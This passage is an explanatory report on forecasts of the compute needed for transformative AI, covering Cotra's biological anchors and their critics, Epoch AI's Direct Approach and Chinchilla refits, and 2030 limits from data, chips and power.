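| Genome | Years per data point, few parameters | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | About 8.8 hours per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | About a year per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
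| Evolution | All nervous systems for 600 million years | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

Each weight is her probability that the anchor describes the least compute that would work. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because machines learn much less from each example than people do. The genome anchor also fit the evidence poorly. A mouse has about as much DNA as a human, so if the genome determined the compute needed, training a mouse-sized model to pick up new video games would have cost only about $2 million, and nobody had managed it.

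### Why the anchors lie so far apart

The medians run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, a range of 13 orders of magnitude. Without the upward adjustment to the lifetime anchor, the range would be 17 orders of magnitude. The values Cotra considered possible cover about 20, since her lowest permitted value is 10²³ and half of the evolution anchor's distribution lies above 10⁴¹.

Uncertainty about the brain's speed explains only a small part of this. Carlsmith's main range for that speed covers four orders of magnitude. In the neural-network formula, a tenfold higher estimate of the speed raises the training compute about 60-fold, because a larger model also needs more data, but this is still less than two orders of magnitude.

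The estimates depend far more on what counts as training. Evolution lasted ten million times as long as a childhood, and the evolution anchor also counts ten billion times as many operations per second, because it includes all animals, even worms. The three neural-network anchors differ only in their horizon. The horizon is a million times longer in the long version than in the short one, which accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude between them. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

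Her case for a long horizon was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution seems to have produced that ability by selecting over many generations, each lasting months or years. A shorter horizon might be enough, because a person can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results without waiting for the results. Developers can also break long reasoning into short steps and train the model on each one. OpenAI's system for the game Dota beat human players in matches of about 20 minutes, although it was trained with a horizon of only about two minutes.

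If training mixes short and long lessons, their average length depends on how quickly the need for longer ones declines. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest lessons, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. The required compute could therefore vary by five orders of magnitude depending on q, which nobody had measured.

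### From FLOP to a date

To turn required compute into dates, Cotra had to forecast how much compute a developer could afford. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She assumed both trends would eventually end. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

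The result was a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She suspected that the model overstated the chance of early dates because it left out obstacles such as regulation.

### Whether biology is a guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". The blogger Scott Alexander described the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022). In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky argues that telescopes form images as our eyes do but differ from eyes by many orders of magnitude in every respect that matters, and nobody would design a telescope by measuring an eye. He argues that evolution and laboratory research are also such different processes that the computation one took to produce a mind can't be used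 to estimate how much the other will take.

Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make any calculation based on the algorithms of 2020 obsolete. When pressed for a biological estimate, he placed the compute needed for training somewhere between that of evolution and that of a human childhood, and expected new methods to bring it closer to the childhood figure. He therefore expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

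Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions the report explicitly did not make. His reply is strongest for the evolution anchor. Cotra agreed that researchers could improve on natural selection, and pointed out that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution. She used the evolution estimate mainly as an upper bound, so showing that researchers can be more efficient than evolution doesn't refute it.

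It works less well for the anchors in the middle, which use biology to estimate how far below the ceiling the requirement falls. They rely on Christiano's comparison of devices with their natural counterparts, which suggests that human designs trail nature by a fairly regular margin. But that comparison was brief and covered other technologies, and the horizon, which matters more than the size of the model, is based mostly on argument. Yudkowsky's objection is strong on this point.

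Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, uses the brain as a guide but gets a much lower estimate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimates the computation needed to run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, assuming someone has already found the algorithm and spent a few years improving it. He takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second and one FLOP per signal, the low end of Carlsmith's range.

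He then argues for a further large reduction, perhaps 100-fold, though he admits he doesn't justify that figure. A laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, someone who understood the brain's algorithm could run it without simulating neurons. Byrnes concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is more than enough and gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer of January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed.

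The low figure has limited bearing on Cotra's question. If the brain needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second instead of 10¹⁵, her medium-horizon anchor falls about 60-fold, to roughly 5 × 10³² FLOP. The lifetime sum falls to 10²³ FLOP, which is less than GPT-3's training used. GPT-3 was far less capable than von Neumann, so either that sum leaves out something evolution contributed or the algorithms of 2020 learned far less well than a brain does. Byrnes believes that a system at von Neumann's level needs important new ideas, so his estimate is about what better algorithms could do, whereas Cotra's is about scaling the algorithms of 2020.

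Byrnes also notes that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for extrapolated language models. He has no good explanation for this gap, which underlies the whole dispute. Cotra's figures show a similar gap. A person learns for a billion seconds, while her short-horizon model would train for the equivalent of 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 30 million years.

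### Errors in required scale and errors in growth

Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022 to a median of about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of the required scale. She now thought that automating AI research would be enough, because it would speed up everything else, and that a model could do this without learning new skills as efficiently as a person. Both views led her to give more weight to smaller models and shorter horizons.

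The compute-optimal training results of 2022, by contrast, called for more data per parameter than she had assumed. At 20 tokens per parameter, her model would need 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, nine times as many as her formula gives. The discovery made training more efficient, but it raised her estimate because she had fixed the size of the model in advance, based on the brain. It would have lowered an estimate that started from a target loss.

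In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander gave a different explanation for the error in the 2020 forecast. He used John Crox's comparison of a later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the figure in Epoch AI's data was 10.7-fold.

The effect of that difference can be worked out separately for each anchor. Starting from GPT-3's 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and holding growth constant, the time needed to reach each median is:

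| Anchor | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 8 | 4 |
| Short horizon | 13 | 7 |
| Genome | 18 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 20 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 26 | 14 |
| Evolution | 31 | 17 |

The dates for the higher anchors are too early because no budget could grow at a constant rate for so long, and Cotra's model slowed the growth for that reason. But the table still shows how errors in the growth rate compare with errors in the compute requirement. Correcting the growth rate moves the date for the medium horizon, which has the largest weight, nine years earlier. Switching from the medium to the short horizon cuts the required compute 3,000-fold but moves the date only six years earlier at the slower growth rate and three at the faster one. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into the later version of the model, the result was 2030, close to the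 date implied by the 11 years in the table.

About three quarters of the error in growth came from algorithms. Cotra had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, and the data showed about 200%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree with the faster rate. Her forecasts of spending and of chip prices were close, though she left out the lengthening of training runs. (If physical compute has grown fivefold a year, as Epoch AI now reports, instead of the 3.6-fold in Crox's comparison, her error was somewhat larger.)

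Alexander traces the mistake to a single study of image-recognition programs, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not work on such a model directly. But even the study's rate is an efficiency gain of only about 70% a year, so her caution accounts for less than a third of the shortfall. The larger problem was that the study measured progress on an easy task, matching a 2012 image classifier. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

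She had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist noticed this early and warned that an elaborate model could depend on one or two weak inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, objected that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the growth rates instead of ranges. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that experienced forecasters in a tournament gave values for hardware costs, spending and algorithms that differed substantially from hers.

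Nobody can yet check the required scale in the same way, because no transformative model exists. Alexander finds that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out. The three lowest anchors carry 35% of the weight and the medium one brings the total to 65%, so the halfway point falls within the medium anchor. This shows that the forecast doesn't depend on the stranger anchors, but it isn't evidence that the medium one is right.

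Alexander also checks Cotra's horizons against METR's measurements. He argues that models already handle most tasks that take people seconds, which would rule out the short-horizon anchor. But METR tests finished models, while Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each data point in training. A model that learned mainly by predicting one token at a time and can now do tasks that take people hours is evidence for her short-horizon anchor, because it suggests that training on short tasks carries over to long ones.

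Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five years after Cotra's 2020 baseline. If algorithms improved threefold a year over that time, the run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, but economic growth has not risen tenfold, so her low weight on that anchor looks justified. The short-horizon median is about 80 times higher than the run's adjusted compute, and the other four medians are higher still.

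## Epoch's estimate from scaling laws

Cotra's forecast relied on guesses about how training a machine compares with a childhood or with evolution. In February 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a method called the Direct Approach, which starts from the scaling law for loss instead of biological comparisons. They objected that Cotra's model had too many free variables and predicted no intermediate milestones that anyone could check before transformative AI arrived.

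The method assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If an expert examines and runs a model's programs and still can't tell them from the work of professional programmers, the model must program at least as well as the professionals, because the expert would notice any shortfall. The compute used to train such a model is therefore enough for human-level programming. It may be much more than necessary, because a model could program well without imitating people, just as software can play excellent Go without playing like a person. So Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper bound.

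Under the scaling law, no finite model matches human text perfectly, so an expert who reads enough of its output will notice a difference. Epoch therefore asks how much output the expert needs, and calls this amount the model's k-performance. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, and nearly all games end sooner, the program probably plays at about grandmaster level or better. For transformative AI, Epoch chose the task of writing scientific papers.

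### From loss to evidence

An ideal judge would know the probability that the model gives to each token and the true probability that a human writer would produce it. If, at some point in a text, human writers would use a certain word 20% of the time and the model would use it 10% of the time, the word's appearance doubles the odds that a human wrote the text. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.69, measures the strength of the evidence, and the judge can add up these logarithms token by token.

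The judge's average evidence per token in human text equals the model's reducible loss. If q is the model's probability for each token and p is the true probability, the model's loss is the average of −ln q and an ideal predictor's loss is the average of −ln p. The difference is the average of ln(p/q), which is the judge's average evidence per token, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives this decomposition as an exact identity for any model. Applying it to a fitted scaling law also requires assuming that the fitted floor E is the ideal predictor's loss.

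The judge starts with even odds and stops on becoming 90% sure either way, when the odds are 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. Since a judge who is 90% sure is wrong one time in ten, the evidence for the right answer averages 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 at the stopping point. Dividing 1.76 by the evidence per token gives the average number of tokens the judge must read. For any level of confidence γ, and for a human judge, the formula is

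tokens needed = slowdown × (2γ − 1) × ln(γ ÷ (1 − γ)) ÷ reducible loss

The slowdown is how many times more text a human needs than the ideal judge does. Someone with a slowdown of 50 would notice only a fiftieth of the available evidence. The formula also assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text, so that a long enough sample is representative. Epoch accepts that this is not strictly true of real language.

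For Chinchilla, which has a reducible loss of about 0.25, the formula implies that an ideal judge would identify the model's writing after 7 tokens. A person with a slowdown of 50 would need about 360 tokens, or 270 words.

### The 10³⁵ figure

In Epoch AI's compute-based framework, Barnett concluded that fewer than about 10³⁵ FLOP, with 2022 algorithms, would probably be enough to train a model whose writing people could hardly tell from a human's over texts longer than the average scientific paper. That is a millionth of Cotra's evolution anchor and close to her medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

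The sum is easy to redo. Under compute-optimal training, both terms of the reducible loss shrink at the same rate as compute grows, by the power αβ/(α + β). With the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, that gives

reducible loss = 1,071 × C^−0.1535

where C is the training compute in FLOP. (The formula for splitting compute between parameters and data in Barnett and Besiroglu's report omits an exponent, but the slip changes the predicted loss by less than 0.1%.)

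At 10³⁵ FLOP, the best split is 3.8 × 10¹⁵ parameters and 4.3 × 10¹⁸ tokens. The parameter term is then 0.0020 and the data term 0.0025, so the reducible loss is 0.0045. The ideal judge needs 1.76 ÷ 0.0045, or about 390 tokens. A person with a slowdown of 10 needs about 3,900 tokens, and one with a slowdown of 50 needs about 19,400.

Epoch AI estimates that the average scientific paper is 5,600 tokens long. The 10³⁵ figure therefore covers one average paper if human judges are at least 14 times slower than the ideal.

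### How much the length and the slowdown matter

The exponent of 0.1535 makes the required compute extremely sensitive to the other inputs. To go undetected for ten times as long, a model needs a tenth of the reducible loss, which takes 10^(1 ÷ 0.1535) times as much compute, or 6.5 orders of magnitude more. A judge who is ten times sharper raises the requirement by the same amount. If the judge had to be 99% sure instead of 90%, the model could go undetected for 2.6 times as long, and the required compute would fall by 2.7 orders of magnitude.

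Barnett and Besiroglu polled their colleagues at Epoch AI to estimate both main inputs. The 15th to 85th percentile range was 3,129 to 141,714 tokens for the required length and 9.85 to 289 for the slowdown. The middle row of the table uses the medians that these ranges imply.

| Required length (tokens) | Slowdown | Reducible loss needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,129 | 289 | 0.16 | 7 × 10²⁴ |
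| 3,129 | 9.85 | 0.0055 | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| 21,000 | 53 | 0.0045 | 1 × 10³⁵ |
| 141,714 | 289 | 0.0036 | 5 × 10³⁵ |
| 141,714 | 9.85 | 0.00012 | 2 × 10⁴⁵ |

The medians give almost exactly the 10³⁵ figure, but the extremes are 20 orders of magnitude apart. Both inputs are unlikely to be extreme at once. If they vary independently, the middle 70% of the distribution runs from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴² FLOP. That range still spans 14 orders of magnitude, about as wide as the gap between Cotra's lowest and highest medians, so replacing biology with a scaling law did not make the estimate much more precise. The lowest row was also below the compute used in the largest training run of early 2023, and Epoch had to adjust its distribution because transformative AI had not arrived.

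Epoch's researchers argued that their uncertainty, unlike Cotra's, could be reduced by experiment. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for being quick and well calibrated. Comparing their speed with the ideal judge's would give the slowdown and show whether it is the same for different kinds of text. The researchers also suggested applying the method to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where the predicted compute could be compared with the compute actually used to master each game. They had not run any of these tests when they published.

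The required length is harder to measure because it depends on what counts as a transformative task. At Barak's rate of 10,000 tokens an hour, 21,000 tokens is about two hours of human work. If the model had to pass for a person over a 40-hour week, or 400,000 tokens, the required compute would rise to about 10⁴³ FLOP.

### Refitting the scaling law

In 2024 Barnett and Besiroglu, with two colleagues, found that the constants themselves were wrong. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered the results of 245 training runs from a chart that Hoffmann and colleagues had published, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240 runs:

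| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Refit, 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

There were two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in their paper's text, which alone roughly doubles the compute the formula gives for the 10³⁵ case. More importantly, their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. This also explains why they reported such small margins of error, which would have required about 600,000 training runs instead of the roughly 400 they had. The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, close to the ratio DeepMind used to train that model, while the original constants imply about 70.

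With the new constants, reducible loss is 2,708 × C^−0.1783. At 10³⁵ FLOP it is 0.0016, so the ideal judge needs about 1,130 tokens instead of 390. Reaching the original target of 0.0045 takes 2.5 × 10³² FLOP, 2.6 orders of magnitude less than before. Nearly all of the reduction is in data. The number of parameters falls by half, to 1.9 × 10¹⁵, but the number of training tokens falls 200-fold, to 2.2 × 10¹⁶. A tenfold increase in the required length now takes 5.6 orders of magnitude more compute instead of 6.5.

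Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, ran Epoch's code with both sets of constants and got a similar result. The median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. When the group used a fit that kept the five outliers, the requirement fell again, to 10³³ FLOP.

The outliers come from models with very little training data for their size, which is a good reason to leave them out. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits a different formula to the same 245 runs and also drops those with the least data, because a model early in its training does not yet follow the power law. Still, five points out of 245 can change the requirement by a factor of ten.

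The floor E causes a deeper problem, because the calculation needs a reducible loss of 0.0045 and the refit's estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03, nearly seven times as large. Any error in E also affects the exponents, because the same data determine both. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that leaving the floor out of a fit to six Pythia models changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. By contrast, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* finds that miscounting every model's parameters by the same factor changes the coefficient A but leaves the exponent α almost the same.

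The fitted floor may also be higher than the true entropy of text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that the next word becomes more predictable when the reader sees more of the preceding text. A model with a short context window therefore has a higher floor than one with a long window, and an ideal judge who reads the whole text can use long-range patterns that the short-window model misses. If the fitted E were too high by just 0.01, the judge would always have at least 0.01 of evidence per token, however large the model became. A person with a slowdown of 53 would then identify the model within about 9,400 tokens, and no amount of compute would extend that to 21,000.

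Newer measurements have not settled where the floor is. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, while the best open model in its comparison, Kimi K2, reaches 0.638. At four bytes per token, the difference is about 0.12 in the units used here, enough for an ideal judge to identify the model in 14 tokens. But the study also tests its results with the floor set as high as 0.638, which would mean Kimi K2 had no reducible loss left.

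### From the requirement to dates

Epoch AI's interactive model, released in 2023, converts the compute requirement into dates using forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms. It uses the 2022 constants but varies α and β with a standard deviation of 0.05. A tenfold increase in length requires 7.8 orders of magnitude more compute if both exponents are one standard deviation lower, and 5.6 if both are one standard deviation higher.

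Because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, the model also shifts the distribution downwards. It multiplies each value's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a requirement of 10³⁵ becomes about 10³². Barnett's personal central estimate in 2023 was also about 10³², give or take three orders of magnitude. The factor of 5/7 is a judgement about how inefficient imitation is and was not derived from data.

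With its latest default settings, the model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI warns that these figures extend past trends and are not its researchers' overall views. Barnett's own median in 2023 was 2045, partly because he expected regulation to cause delays.

Convergence Analysis worked from default settings with a median of 2033 and changed one input at a time:

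| Change | Median date |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown of 5–100 instead of 6.6–433 | 2039 |
| Required length ten times greater | 2057 |
| Slowdown of 2–5 | 2076 |

A tenfold increase in length adds 24 years here, although the 6.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute it requires would take only about six years if effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year. It takes longer because the model limits spending on a training run to a small share of gross world product, roughly 0.01% to 1.5%. Once spending reaches that limit, it can grow only as fast as the world economy.

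Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced Epoch AI's inputs for spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The participants were 80 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and 89 experts, many of them specialists in AI or catastrophic risks. Hadshar kept Epoch AI's compute requirement because the tournament had not asked about it.

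| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

Spending growth was the largest cause of the difference, closely followed by the rate of algorithmic progress. The tournament's forecasts of spending growth were far too low. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold (250%) a year, faster than even Epoch AI's range at the time. The later dates in the table therefore carry little weight now.

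The forecasters probably would not have accepted the model's conclusions anyway. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they put the chance at 3.75%. For the experts, the figures are 65% and 16%. Both groups may have doubted that meeting the compute requirement would be enough, or that gross world product would ever grow by more than 15% in a year, which is how the tournament defined transformative AI.

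### Whether imitation gives an upper bound

The bound may be far too high because an ideal judge uses every difference between a model's text and a person's, including differences unrelated to ability. Such a judge could identify a model by its slight overuse of "however" as well as by its errors of logic. Removing such habits takes compute but doesn't make the model a better scientist. Prediction can also be harder than the work that produced the text. A researcher reads an experiment's result off an instrument, while a model predicting the published paper has to infer the likely result from the preceding pages.

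A commenter on the forum version of Epoch AI's framework called imitation a "really inefficient" way to train a powerful system and expected developers to move to something better. The commenter thought four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, rather than the ten implied by the unadjusted distribution, was a reasonable guess for transformative AI. Barnett replied that his estimate already included a downward correction for this.

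Later models suggest that the commenter was right about the inefficiency. For a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula predicts that a person with a slowdown of 53 would identify the model after about 1,100 tokens, or 2,000 with the refitted constants. At 10,000 tokens an hour, that is between 7 and 12 minutes of human work. Yet by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14.5 hours on METR's tasks. Under this formula, better algorithms can't explain the difference, because even a thirtyfold gain in effective compute would less than double the predicted length. There is reason to expect competence long before indistinguishability, at least in software, because completing half of a set of software tasks is a different test from passing for a human writer, and because developers now use reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

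Other weaknesses could make the estimate too low, in which case it would not be an upper bound. One is that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on general internet text, and a model that can pass for the average internet writer might not pass for a scientist. Epoch AI suggests allowing for this by adding, for example, two orders of magnitude to the estimate. It cites evidence that the exponents in scaling laws are similar across many kinds of data, though the other constants often differ.

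Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who reviewed a draft, finds the approach elegant but questions its model of the human judge. In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), he points out that judges who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it. He suspects that people also misread some of the evidence, taking signs of a machine for signs of a human. He worries too about models whose output is perfect except for an occasional obvious mistake, like the badly drawn hands in some AI-generated pictures.

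Obvious mistakes are a serious problem for the formula because the loss measures how well a model predicts human text, not how good its own text is. A model could write exactly like a person except that one token in every 220 is nonsense. It assigns only 1/220 of its probability to nonsense, so its loss on human text would be just 0.0045 above the floor. The 10³⁵ FLOP model has the same reducible loss and is supposed to fool a person for about 20,000 tokens, but anyone reading the output of the model that writes nonsense would notice it within a few hundred. Real models spread their errors more evenly, but a low loss alone doesn't rule out such mistakes.

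The premise is also harder to defend when the text doesn't record the ability in question. A judge can test a program by running it, but a scientific paper only describes experiments done elsewhere. A model could invent plausible measurements, and a judge who saw only the paper might never find out. Passing this test would show that the model can write like a scientist, not that it can choose a promising question, notice a faulty instrument or abandon an idea after months of failure, since published papers leave most of that out. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, and a judge who repeated the experiments would catch the fraud, but only by using evidence from outside the text, which the reducible loss doesn't measure.

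## Whether data, chips and power can supply the required scale

In December 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared Epoch AI's figure of 10³⁵ FLOP with the compute and text that then existed. His post, *Will scaling work?*, is a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic, and Skeptic presents the calculation. It implies that developers would need roughly a billion times more compute than the largest models of the time had used, and about 100,000 times more data than they had.

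The data figure follows from compute-optimal training. If parameters and data grow equally, half of the nine orders of magnitude come from data, and 4.5 rounds to five. This measures the gap from the data that the largest models had already used. To compare the requirement with all the text that exists, combine the 6ND rule with 20 tokens per parameter:

tokens = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

For 10³⁵ FLOP this gives 5.8 × 10¹⁷ tokens. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens once duplicates are removed. The requirement is about 1,150 times that, or three orders of magnitude more. It is 4.6 orders of magnitude more than the largest known training datasets in 2024, which held about 15 trillion tokens. Patel's figure of five orders of magnitude is therefore about right when compared with the text developers were using, but about two orders of magnitude too high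 when compared with the text on the indexed web.

Under the refitted scaling law of 2024, reaching the reducible loss behind the 10³⁵ figure, 0.0045, takes only 22,000 trillion tokens, or 44 times the web. A developer short of text could train a larger model on less of it, but only up to a point. With the web's 500 trillion tokens, the data term of the refitted formula alone is 0.0087, which is above the target at any model size. Even a model with unlimited parameters would need about 3,000 trillion tokens to reach the target.

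### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

At the time of Epoch AI's 2024 study, training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which would take the largest run from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030. Epoch AI estimated whether power, chips, data and latency would each allow a run of that size, assuming it lasted between two and nine months. The ranges below are 80% confidence intervals.

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose training took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip needs 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed 24-fold,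 to about 6 gigawatts.

The study projected that the power capacity of US data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of that and use 80% of its share, or 8 GW, for one training run. Allowing for uncertainty, the run could have 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

A single campus would probably have only 1 to 5 GW of power, so the largest training runs would have to link several campuses. Linked sites must exchange their results after every batch of training data. On an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre around the United States, each exchange would take about 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run would have time for 240 million exchanges, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Electricity is a bigger obstacle than distance. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, but transmission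 lines typically take about ten.

An H100 chip performs at most 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and training achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 16 million H100s would complete 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months. The study expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. After dividing the chips among competing laboratories and setting some aside to serve users, it estimated that one training run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The estimate ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100s, or 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

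At 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, which would take 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion, or 7.5 × 10²⁸, FLOP. The internet also has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which add about 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second of video. The study then varied the stock of data, the share good enough to use, how many times a model could train on it and the growth of the web. This gave a range of 450 trillion to 23,000 trillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The top of the range depends on generous assumptions, such as twice as many images and seconds of video, 100 tokens for each, and ten passes over the data.

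Latency is the minimum time a training step takes, however many chips share the work. A network processes each batch layer by layer, and no layer can start before the previous one finishes. The study put the minimum at about 120 microseconds per layer, most of it spent passing results between chips. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. The study assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the rumoured size for GPT-4. Under these assumptions, the largest model a developer could train in nine months has about 700 trillion parameters. It would have some 900 layers, so each batch would take about a tenth of a second, and its 14,000 trillion training tokens would make 230 million batches. Training it would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Accounting for slower links between servers, and letting batches grow with the model, gives a range of 3 × 10³⁰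 to 1 × 10³² FLOP.

| Limit in 2030 | Supply for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 450–23,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Batches of about 60 million tokens or more | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to run short first and chips second. That order depends on also training on images and video and repeating text, because a single pass over the web's text would support a run less than half that size.

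### Chips, power and spending in 2026

Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together, those chips could have completed a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months. OpenAI could use the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in that time if it had used them only for that run.

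Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. By its count, the total stock grew 2.6-fold in a year. Both rates are within the range of the 2024 study, which assumed that chip numbers and chip speeds together would raise production 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. As expected, packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 160 million H100-equivalents in spring 2028. A developer with a tenth of the stock could then do the 2 × 10²⁹ run in six months using all its chips. By early 2029, it could do the run with half of them.

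The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at 1,037 MW, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. The figure with cooling is near the middle of the 2024 study's range for 2030, but less than half of the 6 GW needed for the on-trend run.

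Individual developers already have more power than any single site provides. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. This power is spread over many sites and also runs models for customers. The 6 GW estimate for 2030 also assumed more efficient chips, so the same power supports less training now. Even so, power looks less scarce than it did in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates AI's demand at tens of gigawatts worldwide, whereas the earlier study projected 30 GW for AI in the United States by 2030.

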